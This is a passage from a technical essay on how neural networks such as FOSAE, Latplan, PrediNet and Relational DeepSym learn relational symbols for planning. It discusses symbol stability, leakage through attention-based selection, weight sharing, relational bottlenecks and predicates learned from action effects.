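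However, the network cannot learn a relation outside the permitted form. "The tiles are next to each other in some direction" depends on two differences at once, so a rule for it would have to combine several thresholds. FOSAE's predicate networks have two fully connected layers and no prescribed form. They could learn adjacency directly, but they could just as well learn the odd-sum relation from the opening example, which few people would guess.

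### Different bits for the same scene

The flipping bits in Latplan's code are an example of what Asai and Kajino (2019) call the symbol stability problem in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. They define a representation as stable if the same environment always receives the same symbols, even when the inputs differ in ways one has agreed to ignore, such as faint noise in an image.

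They identify two causes. One is the random noise in Gumbel-Softmax, which is easy to remove. After training, they simply chose the more probable value for each bit, and identical images then always produced identical bits. The other is variation in the images themselves. When a bit has a 0.51 probability of being true, a tiny change in the picture can flip it, even if the network has no randomness.

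Asai and Kajino measured the second effect in Latplan's State AutoEncoder. They took 100 images from each of several puzzles and encoded each image 100 times, adding fresh noise each time. For an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits and a 100-bit code, the average variance of a bit was 0.0086. A bit that is true with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so on average one or two of the 100 bits differed from their usual value in each noisy copy. The rebuilt pictures were still nearly perfect because the decoder had learned to ignore the unreliable bits, so the reconstruction loss did not eliminate them.

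Changes in bits the decoder does not need still affect planning, because a planner treats two bit strings that differ in one place as different states. When Asai and Kajino added Gaussian noise to the start and goal images, Latplan with 100-bit codes solved only 6 of 100 problems, even though they had supplied it with every legal move. They then added a penalty for each true bit during training, so that unneeded bits would settle at false. The variance for the handwritten puzzle fell to 0.0000037, or less than one changed bit in a thousand copies, and Latplan solved 33 problems. Without image noise, both versions solved all 100.

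The original Latplan was more stable than it should have been because its program mistakenly reversed the sign of one term in the published loss function. That term is meant to push each bit towards an even chance of being true. Correcting the sign raised the variance for the handwritten puzzle about tenfold, to 0.084. A detail of training that has no visible effect on the reconstructed image can therefore affect whether a bit is stable enough to interpret.

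Asai and Kajino ran these experiments on propositional codes and did not test FOSAE, but they argue that any system that grounds its own symbols may have the problem. There is some reason to expect it in FOSAE, because they found that unstable bits appear when a code has more capacity than it needs. The inspected FOSAE uses 1,250 bits to represent a puzzle, although 19 bits are enough to give each arrangement its own number.

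FOSAE's attention networks add another source of instability. In Latplan's code, a near tie affects one bit. In FOSAE, if an attention network is nearly tied between tile 2 and tile 3, a slight change in the features can switch its selection. Every predicate in that unit then receives a different argument tuple, so up to 50 bits could change at once in the inspected version. This could happen even if none of the 50 predicates were near a tie and each returned the correct truth value for the tiles it received.

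### What the choice of objects can carry

Another difficulty, which would remain even if the images were free of noise, is that a bit can depend on parts of the scene that its predicate does not test. This can happen because an attention network receives the whole scene, while the decoder receives only the bits. This is an inference from how FOSAE's parts are connected, not an experimental result, and it does not show how often trained networks behave this way.

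In the 8-puzzle, every square holds a tile or the blank. Suppose a unit with one argument always selects the object in the top-left square, and its predicate tests only whether that object is tile 1. The unit's bit is then true exactly when tile 1 is at the top left, which is useful to the decoder. If a person looks at pictures of the selected objects, each drawn in its place, every true case shows tile 1 at the top left and every false case shows something else there. Unless another unit applies the same predicate to tile 1 in a different square, the person would naturally read the predicate as "a is tile 1, and it is at the top left". This attributes to the predicate information that came from the selection. Feeding the predicate network tile 1 in the bottom row would expose the error, because it would still return true.

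In this example, the reader can at least find the missing information in the picture, since the selected tile's position is one of its features. But the selection can also depend on an object that never appears as an argument. In the earlier scene with three tiles, with the same predicate "a is tile 1", the attention network could select tile 1 whenever tile 3 is in the left column, and tile 2 otherwise. The bit is true at the start. If tile 3 slides right, the selection switches to tile 2 and the bit becomes false. The bit always shows whether tile 3 is in the left column, and the decoder can learn to use it that way, although no predicate has ever received tile 3.

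Tile 1 has not moved, and the predicate is still true of it, but a person who took the bit for a fixed fact about tile 1 would conclude that the move had changed something about it. Plans are ambiguous in the same way, because Asai gives the planner only the bits, without the selected objects. An action's effect appears as "this bit becomes false", which could mean that the relation stopped holding between the same objects or that the unit now selects different ones. To tell which, a reader needs a record of each unit's selections before and after the action.

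PrediNet's queries also depend on the whole image, so its selections can change with objects elsewhere. But each head outputs the coordinates of its two selections along with the differences, so later layers and human readers can detect when a selection has moved.

The same kind of effect occurs in networks built to explain classifications. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied L2X, a method in which a selector chooses the most important parts of an input and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. When the selector could choose only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96% of the digits. One pixel's brightness says very little about a digit, but the selector had access to the whole image and could encode the answer in its choice of pixel. Because the two networks trained together, the predictor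 learned to decode that choice.

L2X resembles FOSAE in that its selector uses the Concrete distribution, also called Gumbel-Softmax, and trains jointly with the network that uses the selection. However, L2X's predictor has access to the chosen pixel's position, while FOSAE's decoder does not receive the attention weights. In FOSAE, information about which object was selected has to pass through the predicates, at no more than P bits per unit. A predicate can pass this information on by identifying the object it receives, which is easy in the 8-puzzle because the tile's number is among the features.

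Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, show that a predictor can be accurate even when the selected values contain little of the information it needs. Suppose the task is to predict the sum of two independent bits. The selector reveals the first bit if the sum is 2, the second if it is 1, and neither if it is 0. A predictor that knows this scheme can always infer the sum from which bit, if any, is revealed. It sees an average of only 0.75 bits, whereas calculating the sum from the bits' values requires both.

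They also prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values, not on the answer or on anything left out. In the examples above, if we treat whole objects as the selected values, selecting tile 1 in every scene meets this condition. So does selecting whatever is at the top left, because the object's own position determines whether it is selected. Selecting tile 1 or tile 2 according to tile 3's column violates the condition. FOSAE's design does not enforce it, since every attention network can use all N objects.

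Oosterhuis and colleagues enforce it by selecting in rounds. Each choice can use only values revealed in earlier rounds and cannot be undone. FOSAE would then have to select the first argument without any information about the scene, and each later argument could depend only on those already selected. This would rule out hidden signals about tile 3, but it would also prevent a unit from searching for the object at the top left, which is one of the more useful things attention does. A less drastic option is to leave the network as it is and test it after training, by keeping the selected objects in place, rearranging the others and counting how often the selection changes.

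## What sharing weights across argument tuples does

FOSAE's units share their predicate networks. In the version with 25 units, pred₁ therefore receives up to 25 different pairs of objects from every scene, and training has to find one set of weights that works for all of them. Asai expects this to produce conditions that many pairs have in common. Without sharing, the network could apply a predicate to the same few combinations of objects in every scene, and the predicate might memorise them.

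### Why memorising one tuple is a poor strategy

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the weight changes. Let L be the reconstruction loss, θ a weight in predicate network p, and z_up the bit that this network returns in unit u. The gradient is a sum over the units:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_u (∂L/∂z_up)(∂z_up/∂θ)

If a change in θ improves the bit in one unit and worsens it in another, the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. When a change improves the bit in many units, their terms add up.

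In the three-tile puzzle, suppose unit 1 always selects tiles 1 and 2, and unit 2 always selects tiles 2 and 3. A predicate that has memorised a single tuple might be true only when a is tile 1 at the top left and b is tile 2 at the top right. In unit 1, it is true in 2 of the 24 arrangements, so its result carries about 0.41 bits of information on average. In unit 2, it is never true, so its result carries no information. Left-of is true in 8 of the 24 arrangements in each unit, so its result carries about 0.92 bits in either one. These results are the decoder's only input, so left-of is far more useful to it.

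Sharing also makes a unit redundant if it repeats another unit's selection. If each unit had its own predicate networks, two units could select the same pair and still return different bits.

However, a predicate network with shared weights can still memorise. In the 8-puzzle, the network can identify its tiles by their numbers, so it could compare columns when a is tile 1 and rows when a is tile 2. Every unit would have the same weights, but a person who worked out the condition from examples with tile 1 would be wrong about tile 2.

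### The comparison with convolution

Asai compares the shared predicate networks to the filters of a convolutional layer, which apply the same weights to every patch of an image. The convolutional layer in PrediNet, for example, covers a 36 × 36 pixel colour image with 25 overlapping patches and applies 32 filters to each. Each filter has 12 × 12 × 3 = 432 weights, so the layer needs 13,824 weights, ignoring a few constants. Separate filters for each patch would need 25 times as many, or 345,600. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every pixel, would need about 3.1 million. Sharing weights also means that a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to one in any other corner, without needing training examples there.

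A predicate network applies the same weights to different tuples of objects, much as a convolutional layer applies the same filter to different image patches. If left-of works for a pair that unit 1 selects, it also works when unit 2 selects that pair. Unlike a convolutional layer, which covers every patch in a fixed order, FOSAE applies its predicates only to the tuples that its units select.

PrediNet's 32 heads likewise share their 16 axes. Each patch has 34 features, so the axes take 34 × 16 = 544 weights. Giving every head its own axes would raise this to 17,408, still far fewer than the 870,400 weights that compute the heads' queries. Sharing therefore saves less than 2% of PrediNet's weights. It mainly affects which relations PrediNet can learn, because each has to be useful for many pairs.

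Shanahan and colleagues found that PrediNet did better with 32 heads and 16 relations than with 16 heads and 32 relations, so using each relation on more pairs helped more than adding relations. They also found that training was more stable with 64 heads, and they suggest that extra heads may enrich the description of the scene as well.

### What the arity comparison measured

Earlier work had not shown that relations between objects help a network to model a scene, and Asai tested this on the 8-puzzle. For each arity from one to three, Asai tried combinations of up to 20 units and up to 20 predicates. Asai then picked the network with the fewest weights among those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.1. Asai also tested a version with a single nine-argument unit, in which each predicate could depend on the whole scene and ran only once per scene, and Latplan's State AutoEncoder, which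 has no predicates.

| Network | Units | Predicates | Bits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSAE, arity 1 | 18 | 5 | 90 | 287,343 |
| FOSAE, arity 2 | 9 | 6 | 54 | 268,273 |
| FOSAE, arity 3 | 9 | 7 | 63 | 303,302 |
| FOSAE, arity 9 | 1 | 171 | 171 | 811,828 |
| State AutoEncoder | none | none | 18 | 3,404,467 |

Arity 2 needs 6.6% fewer weights than arity 1, but arity 3 needs 5.6% more. Asai nevertheless states that both need fewer, and concludes that relations make the representation more compact. Asai gives one figure for each arity and doesn't report the variation between runs. The selected network is the smallest of up to 400 to pass a threshold, so a lucky or unlucky run could easily change the result by a few per cent.

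The difference in bits is larger, at 54 against 90, but these are not the fewest bits possible for each arity, because Asai selected the networks by weights. Asai also plotted the error against the number of units and predicates, and reports that higher arities did better at equal code length. Higher arities should have some advantage whatever the predicates express. A binary predicate can ignore one argument and act as a unary one, so a network with arity 2 can do everything that a network with arity 1 can, and it has more weights for the same number of bits.

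We can find how few bits each arity needs in principle by designing the codes by hand. With one argument, eight units could each select a different tile and use four bits to number its square. The blank's square follows from the others, so 32 bits are enough. With two arguments, four units could each select a pair of tiles. Two tiles can occupy 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of squares, so each unit needs seven bits, or 28 in all. Three units with three arguments would need nine bits each, or 27 in all, and one unit with all nine objects would need 19. The total falls as arity rises because two objects never share a square, so numbering their positions together wastes fewer codes. These predicates don't have to be relations that a person would recognise.

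The trained networks used 90, 54, 63 and 171 bits, all far from these limits. The network with nine arguments had the most to gain but performed worst. Asai takes its poor result as further evidence that relations help, but such a network can in principle use the same short code as the State AutoEncoder, which worked with 18 bits. It may instead have done poorly because it is hard to train nine attention networks to select nine different objects.

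The State AutoEncoder's code is by far the shortest, at 18 bits. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to place the eight tiles and the blank, and numbering them all would take 19 bits (log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5). Eighteen bits are enough for the half that legal moves can reach from any one starting position. On this puzzle the first-order code is three times as long as the propositional one, and its advantage is that it needs fewer weights.

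FOSAE with arity 2 has about a thirteenth as many weights as the State AutoEncoder. Asai attributes the gap to sharing, since the State AutoEncoder has to learn each bit separately even when several bits carry similar information about different objects. This is plausible, but Asai tuned the State AutoEncoder for the fewest bits and FOSAE for the fewest weights, and the two also process the input differently. A fairer test of sharing would compare FOSAE with a copy in which each unit has its own predicate networks, but Asai does not report this comparison. Comparing FOSAE at different arities is not such a test either, because the network with arity 1 reuses each predicate 18 times per scene and the one with arity 2 only 9 times.

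Asai's explanation of why relations save bits also has a gap. Four statements can place two objects: object 1 is in column 0 and row 0, and object 2 is in column 1 and row 0. Asai replaces the two statements about object 2 with x-next(1, 2), which leaves three. But x-next gives only object 2's column. Giving its row takes a fourth statement, so nothing is saved. Three bits can't be enough whatever relations they represent, because two tiles have 12 arrangements on a two-by-two grid and three bits can distinguish only eight.

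### New scenes and new objects

The common claim that sharing weights helps a network to generalise depends on what researchers held back from training. Asai generated 20,000 pairs of 8-puzzle states, trained FOSAE on 18,000 and tested it on the other 2,000. The test scenes contained the same nine objects in different arrangements.

New arrangements consist mostly of familiar pairs. There are 72 ordered pairs of different objects and 72 ordered pairs of different squares, so a binary predicate can receive 72 × 72 = 5,184 different tuples, excluding those that pair an object with itself. Each one, such as tile 1 at the top left with tile 2 in the centre, occurs in 1 of every 72 arrangements. If the training scenes are a fair sample, at least 250 of them contain it. A predicate network that had memorised all 5,184 answers without learning a general condition would therefore do as well on the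 test scenes as one that had learned left-of. The test shows that FOSAE can handle new combinations of known tuples, but not what a predicate would output for an unfamiliar object, and the input has no room for a tenth tile.

Shanahan and colleagues gave PrediNet a harder test with their Relations Game, in which a network receives an image of objects on a three-by-three grid and decides whether a given relation holds. The training objects were pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) in 25 colours. One test set used hexominoes (shapes made of six squares), and the other used striped squares. Neither test set contained any of the training shapes or colours, so memorising training objects could not help directly.

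The experiments compared PrediNet with four networks that differed only in the central module. The first had one fully connected layer and the second had two. The third was a relation net, which joins the features of every pair of patches, passes each pair through the same small network and averages the results. The fourth used the kind of attention found in language models. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, after 100,000 training batches. The results are for the striped objects, except on the last task, which has results only for hexominoes.

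| Task | One layer | Two layers | Relation net | Attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 93.3 | 94.0 | 72.9 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Between | 96.9 | 97.3 | 65.2 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Occurs | 73.2 | 87.3 | 62.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| Xoccurs | 78.2 | 80.8 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 95.5 |
| Colour/shape | 66.1 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 96.9 | 97.8 |

"Same" means that two objects match in shape, colour and orientation. "Between" requires three objects in a line, with the outer two matching. In "occurs", the object in the top row must match one in the bottom row, and "xoccurs" also requires the other two objects in the bottom row to differ from each other. Guessing gives 50% on these tasks and 25% on the colour/shape task, which has four possible answers.

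PrediNet came first on every task, by a wide margin on xoccurs. The relation net came last or nearly last, although it shares weights across every pair of patches. Even the fully connected networks, which share no weights in the central module, did better. So sharing weights is not enough to produce relations that work for new objects. Averaging over pairs may partly explain the relation net's poor results, since 25 patches make 625 ordered pairs and only a few contain the objects that matter.

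### From columns to rows

Shanahan and colleagues also tested whether a network could reuse its relations in a different task. They trained each network on one set of tasks, then froze everything except a small output network, which they reset and trained on new tasks. The output network could succeed only if the frozen part already supplied the information it needed.

In the most demanding case, the original tasks were to recognise five patterns in a column of three objects, such as ABA, where the outer two match and the middle one differs. The new tasks were to recognise the same patterns in a row. PrediNet reached 85% on striped objects, while the other four networks stayed at chance. The results were similar when the original tasks used three column patterns and the new task was to decide whether two rows had the same pattern. When the original tasks used row patterns instead, PrediNet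 did about as well as before but beat only two of the other networks. This was the only one of the four task combinations in which PrediNet did not come first.

Fully connected layers have a simple reason to fail at this, since they compare the top and bottom squares with different weights from those they use for left and right. Training on columns therefore does little to improve their comparisons across rows. PrediNet applies the same axes to any two objects its heads select. An analysis of a trained network also showed that most heads did not consistently attend to fixed places in the image, which would make it easier to move from columns to rows. But the relation net and the attention network also share weights across positions, and both stayed at chance. Shanahan and colleagues did not test a PrediNet with separate axes for each head, so their results support the design as a whole but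 do not show how much sharing contributes.

### Restricting what passes through

Later researchers paid more attention to how a network compares objects. Altabaa and Lafferty (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, point out that a general-purpose network can model a relation from the joined features of two objects, but nothing makes it compare the two. They are criticizing relation nets, but FOSAE's predicate networks also receive their arguments in this form. Altabaa and Lafferty compute relations from inner products instead. An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the lists are similar.

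Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, give the general idea a name. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations between objects, and not the objects' own features, reach the later parts of a network. Take a dog, a cat and the same dog again. If the network gives each animal a list of length 1, and the two lists have nothing in common, the inner products are

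`1 0 1`
`0 1 0`
`1 0 1`

A plane, a car and the same plane again produce the same table as an ABA sequence of animals. A network that receives only this table can therefore learn the pattern from animals and immediately apply it to vehicles.

Webb and colleagues describe an experiment with 100 objects in which networks had to complete such patterns. Most networks did well when trained on all the objects. When they were trained on only five and tested on the other 95, only a network with a relational bottleneck did well, while PrediNet and the relation net failed. PrediNet had succeeded in the Relations Game, but the training set there contained 37 shapes (counting rotations and reflections) in 25 colours, or 925 different objects. Five objects make only 25 ordered pairs, which a network can easily memorise, so sharing weights across tuples helps only if the tuples are varied enough.

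Several of the review's authors designed the networks that it favours, so an independent comparison would be useful. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg et al., 2022) comes closest, although it also introduces its own network, CoRelNet. CoRelNet computes a table of similarities like the one above and passes only this table to a small output network. Kerg and colleagues tested CoRelNet and PrediNet on the Relations Game, showing the squares of the grid one at a time and training for only 2,500 steps. On hexominoes, averaged over ten runs, CoRelNet scored 92.2% on xoccurs and PrediNet 67.2%. In deciding whether two rows had the same pattern, CoRelNet scored 97.7% and PrediNet 50.3%, which is chance. PrediNet had scored 95.4% on xoccurs in the original experiments, so the shorter training or the different presentation probably explains much of its drop.

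In another task, left-of, the darker of two objects has to be to the left of the lighter one. PrediNet scored 94.9% and CoRelNet 99.2%, but the relation net scored only 51.0%.

Two further experiments by Kerg and colleagues suggest why the bottleneck works. When they gave the output network the objects' features as well as the similarities, accuracy on new objects fell, because the network could fit details of the training objects. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the symmetric inner product, which treats both objects alike, with one that first applies a different learned transformation to each object. The more flexible version can represent the symmetric one, but training did not produce it.

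The restriction can also reduce accuracy. CoRelNet scored only 47.2% on the colour/shape task, against 74.9% for PrediNet and 89.1% for an ordinary attention network. It computes a single similarity for each pair, so two objects that match only in colour can get the same similarity as two that match only in shape. Networks that make several comparisons per pair avoid this problem. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to represent the relevant feature dimensions separately, which would make its relations easier to describe.

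FOSAE cannot have a strict relational bottleneck, because its decoder has to reconstruct each object's own features. Language models must likewise keep track of particular words as well as the relations between them. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) therefore replaces only some of the attention heads in a small language model with relational heads. An ordinary head selects earlier words and passes on their features. In the full version of the design, a relational head passes on a symbol that marks where the information came from, along with a list of comparisons between two words. It uses the same comparison weights for every pair of words.

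After training on 10 million words, the best model with relational heads scored 70.66% on BLiMP, and the best standard model scored 68.16%. BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model prefers the correct sentence of a pair. Among models with twelve heads, the average score was highest when half the heads were relational, and it tended to be lower with more relational heads. Most of the comparisons used only three runs, and the two groups of models also differed in other ways, such as how their weights were initialized. Relational heads may therefore account for only part of the small gain.

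### Two conditions joined by "and"

A predicate that works for many objects does not necessarily compare its arguments. For example, "a is in the left column and b is in the right column" depends on both arguments, but it consists of a condition on a and a separate condition on b. On the two-by-two grid, it is true of exactly the same tuples as left-of, so the two predicates are indistinguishable in any scene on that grid.

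With three columns, numbered 0 to 2, left-of cannot be written as "f(a) and g(b)", with a separate condition on each argument. Left-of is true for columns 0 and 1 and for columns 1 and 2. Swapping the second arguments of these pairs gives columns 0 and 2, which satisfy left-of, and columns 1 and 1, which do not. If a predicate has the form "f(a) and g(b)", such a swap can never produce a false case, because both values of a satisfy f and both values of b satisfy g. A single failed swap therefore proves that a predicate does not have this form. This test needs only access to the predicate network and some pairs that make it true.

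Sharing weights does not rule out such predicates. The two conditions can be the same in every unit, hold for many different tuples and give the decoder useful information. Such predicates are also easy to learn. In a network that receives columns as one-hot vectors, a single neuron can compute "a is in the left column and b is in the right column" by adding two inputs and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. Left-of also takes one neuron, so it is no simpler than the pair of conditions. Asai reads four of the five FOSAE predicates in the published examples as a condition on a and a condition on b.

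A network restricted to comparing objects by an inner product, which Webb and colleagues call "inherently relational", can still test a separate condition on each object. If it represents each object by one number, 1 if the object is in the bottom row and 0 if not, the inner product of two objects is 1 exactly when both are in the bottom row. If each argument has its own transformation, the network can turn a into the constant 1 and b into 1 or 0 according to whether it is tile 2. The result is "b is tile 2", which does not depend on a. Altabaa and Lafferty note that inner products of this more flexible type can approximate any continuous function of two arguments.

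PrediNet's differences have a similar weakness. If an axis gives 1 for tile 2 and 0 for everything else, the difference between a and b exceeds 0.5 exactly when a is tile 2 and b is not. However, the other 15 axes also have to be useful for many pairs of objects. An axis with more than two values, such as the column number, also produces a real comparison.

This limits what Asai's arity comparison could show, even if repeated runs confirmed it. A reliable advantage for arity 2 would suggest that the predicates used both arguments, but predicates of the form "f(a) and g(b)" also use both, without comparing them. One could test whether comparing objects saves bits by training a version of FOSAE whose predicates can only take that form and checking whether it needs more than 54 bits.

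## How the training objective shapes what predicates mean

FOSAE's design determines how many objects a predicate takes and ensures that every unit applies the same condition, but it does not determine what that condition is. The training objective, the quantity minimised during training, narrows the choice but usually leaves many predicates that meet it equally well.

### Many codes for one scene

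Suppose training has given FOSAE two predicates, p, which behaves like left-of, and q, which behaves like above. Now replace q with r, which is true when exactly one of p and q is true:

| Where a is, compared with b | p (left-of) | q (above) | r (exactly one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left and above | true | true | false |
| Only to the left | true | false | true |
| Only above | false | true | true |
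| Neither | false | false | false |

Each of the four cases still has its own combination of values under p and r, so the change loses no information. The decoder can recover q, which is true when exactly one of p and r is true, and rebuild every scene as accurately as before. Both pairs can therefore reach the same reconstruction loss. Sharing weights does not favour the original pair either, because r depends on the same two objects as p and q, so one predicate network can compute it for every unit.

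The predicate r is the harder one for a person to interpret. In the opening scene, tile 1 is at the top left, tile 2 at the top right and tile 3 at the bottom left, and r is true of (1, 2), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Most people would guess that r means "a is to the left of b or above it". On this grid, that guess fails only when a is at the top left and b is at the bottom right, which doesn't occur in this scene because the bottom-right square is empty.

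There are 4! = 24 ways to give four cases four different two-bit codes. In 8 of them, the predicates are left-of and above, possibly in the other order or negated. In the other 16, one of the two predicates is "exactly one of left-of and above" or its negation. With three predicates, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the codes, and only 48 of them keep the original predicates, possibly reordered or negated.

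Changing the order does no harm because the machine-generated labels have no meaning. Negation makes a predicate slightly harder to interpret. "a is not to the left of b" holds for 8 of the 12 ways to place two tiles on the grid, so its true cases have less in common, but a reader can still recognize "left of" by also looking at the false cases.

Training may favour one code even when the loss does not. A single neuron can compute left-of but not r, so r may be harder to learn. Extra terms in the objective can also favour one code, such as the penalty for true bits that Asai and Kajino added to Latplan to make its code more stable. If two tiles occupy each of the 12 placements equally often, left-of and above are each true in 4 of them and r in 6. Of the 24 codes, only those that use left-of and above, in either order, keep the total number of true bits down to 8. The penalty selects the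 readable pair here, but only because those predicates are true less often than the alternatives. If a were to the left of b in most training scenes, the same penalty would favour "a is not to the left of b".

### Predicting what an action changes

FOSAE has to preserve everything in the object features. If colour is among a block's features, some bits must record it, even if a robot lifts red and blue blocks in the same way. A network that only has to predict the results of actions doesn't need to encode colour.

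In *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers*, Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues (2023) trained a network of this kind, Relational DeepSym, on data from a simulated robot arm. The table held two to four blocks, some short and some long. The robot grasped a random block at its centre or 7.5 cm to one side, then released it on top of another block or 7.5 cm to the left or right. The network received each block's type and its position relative to the grasped block. It had to predict how far every block moved just after the pick-up and just after the release, excluding the sideways movement in between.

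Relations matter here because blocks can rest on one another. If the robot lifts a long block with a short one on top, both rise. To predict the short block's movement, the network needs some information about how the two blocks are arranged, but nobody labels any pair as "on top of".

Relational DeepSym computes a few bits for each block from that block's features alone. A second network gives each block i two lists of d numbers, a query q_i and a key k_i. The truth value of a relation between blocks i and j is

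r(i, j) = GumbelSigmoid(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i · k_j is an inner product, and GumbelSigmoid is the function that produces Latplan's near-binary bits. Suppose d = 2, q₁ = (2, 0) and k₂ = (1, 3). The inner product is 2, and dividing by √2 gives about 1.41. Without noise and at temperature 1, r(1, 2) is about 0.80, which rounds to true. If q₂ = (0, 1) and k₁ = (4, −2), r(2, 1) is about 0.20, which rounds to false. So r(1, 2) and r(2, 1) can differ, as they should for a relation like "on top of".

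FOSAE uses attention only to select a predicate's arguments, but in Relational DeepSym the attention weight for each ordered pair of objects is the relation's truth value. Relational DeepSym computes these weights with a sigmoid instead of the softmax used in an ordinary attention layer. The sigmoid treats each pair separately, so an object can stand in the relation to several others or to none.

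The network then uses the relations to pass information between blocks. It combines the bits of each block j with the robot's action into a vector v_j, and block i receives the sum

h_i = Σ_j r(i, j) v_j

With several relations, block i receives one sum for each. The decoder predicts the movement of block i from these sums, and training minimises

L = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_i (ê_i − e_i)²

where M is the number of examples in a training batch, m runs over those examples, and ê_i and e_i are the predicted and actual movements of block i. The relations do not appear in L. Training changes a relation only if the change improves the predicted movements.

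Adding up the vectors rules out some of the recodings that FOSAE permits. For example, suppose relation 1 holds between a block and two others that have identical bits. If relation 2 holds with neither, "exactly one of relations 1 and 2" holds with two blocks. If relation 2 instead holds with one of them and with a third identical block, "exactly one" still holds with two blocks. Replacing relation 2 with "exactly one" would therefore lose information, because the decoder would get the same sums in both situations. Swapping relations 1 and 2 throughout would still make no difference. A relation that improves predictions also need not have a short description.

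Ahmetoglu and colleagues compared the network with two predecessors that also predict effects. The original DeepSym takes a fixed number of objects and has no explicit relations. An "attentive" version handles varying numbers of objects, but its attention weights are not binary, and it computes them from the object symbols instead of the original features. The table gives the error in centimetres, averaged over five runs and summed over three directions for both the pick-up and the release.

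| Blocks on the table | DeepSym | Attentive version | Relational DeepSym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.55 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 2 to 4, mixed | 2.38 | 1.86 | 1.35 |

Relational DeepSym had the smallest error in every row, and the differences were statistically significant. The comparison with the original DeepSym is less informative because the researchers had to adapt it to a task with varying numbers of blocks. When the networks predicted several actions in sequence, errors accumulated, and Relational DeepSym was only slightly more accurate than the others.

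The learned symbols depend on the training loss, which here is for predicting effects. Ahmetoglu and colleagues plotted the positions at which each four-bit object symbol appeared. One symbol appeared only for long blocks, two for short blocks below the grasped block, and three mainly for short blocks above it. No symbol specialised in position along the x-axis, which the researchers attribute to that position not helping to predict effects. Of the four learned relations, one held only between blocks aligned along the y-axis. The other three held over a wide range of positions and block types, and the researchers suggest that these relations matter less.

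### Planning with the learned relations

Besides truth values, a planner needs rules for actions. In *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024) extracted such rules from a trained Relational DeepSym with one bit per object and three relations. The rules are lifted, meaning they contain variables and apply to any suitable blocks.

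In one recorded action, the robot puts block 3 on block 1, and the object bit is true only of block 3. In another, it puts block 2 on block 3, and the bit is true only of block 2. These become the same case if we call the block that moves "a", its destination "b" and the remaining block "c": the robot puts a on b, and the bit is true only of a. The researchers grouped actions in this way, using the relations as well as the object bits, and took the most common result in each group as the rule's effect. To limit the number of groups, they left out blocks that were neither involved in the action nor touching a block that was.

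They wrote the rules in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, and gave them to Fast Downward, the planner that Latplan uses. With these rules, Fast Downward solved more problems than a planner based on the attentive version. In one example it found a plan for eight blocks, although training had used no more than four. Latplan could not have done this without retraining.

However, Ahmetoglu and colleagues had to remove from each goal the relations between blocks that were not in contact, because "spurious relations" could prevent the planner from finding a plan. The loss may explain why these relations appear. When moving one block does not disturb another, the correct prediction may be the same whatever value the relation has for that pair, so training does not determine the value. The program that removed the spurious relations used contact information that the network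 had not learned.

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planner succeeded using only the learned symbols. Their networks again learned the symbols without labels, only by predicting effects. They created each problem by making one to five random moves from a starting arrangement, and counted a plan as successful if every block ended within 5 cm of its goal. A planner that assumed the most common result of each action solved 62% of the one-move problems and 22% of the five-move problems.

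One reason for the failures is that a symbolic state covers many physical states, and the same action can have different results in them. Dogangun and colleagues therefore kept every observed result of an action with its frequency. They drew 100 versions of the rules at random, each with one result per action, and searched for a plan in every version. This raised success to 72% on one-move problems and 29% on five-move problems. They also state that the network does not learn the relations perfectly, so the rules contain its mistakes.

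The full system plans at two levels. A second network, with the same architecture but without near-binary values, checks each symbolic plan by predicting where the blocks will end up. Its mean error was 2.01 cm, compared with 3.34 cm for the symbolic network, so binary symbols reduced accuracy somewhat. Of the symbolic plans that passed the check, 94% succeeded. If none passed, the system searched for a plan using only the second network's predictions.

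The symbolic level solved about 60% of the problems, mostly the easier ones, in an average of 0.006 seconds. The second network's search took 0.93 seconds on the same problems. The two-level system's success rate did not differ significantly from that of the search alone. Because the fallback works without the binary relations, the system's overall success is weak evidence about the quality of those relations. The purely symbolic planners' success rates are better evidence, and they fall quickly as problems get longer.

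### Rewarding simple rules and useful predicates

The effect loss evaluates a relation by predicted movements, and the researchers extract the rules afterwards. A system can also learn predicates and action rules together. Asai named the extraction of action rules as the next step after FOSAE, and *Grounding Lifted PDDL Action Models* (Asai, 2020) presented a successor, FOSAE++, that learns compact lifted PDDL rules from images without labelled actions. Asai describes it as the first unsupervised neural system to support first-order logic fully in such rules, whereas earlier systems produced only propositions or properties of single objects, or needed action labels. FOSAE++ appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The list of published Latplan papers in Asai's *Research Statement* has no entry that seems to match it, so it may not have gone beyond the workshop stage.

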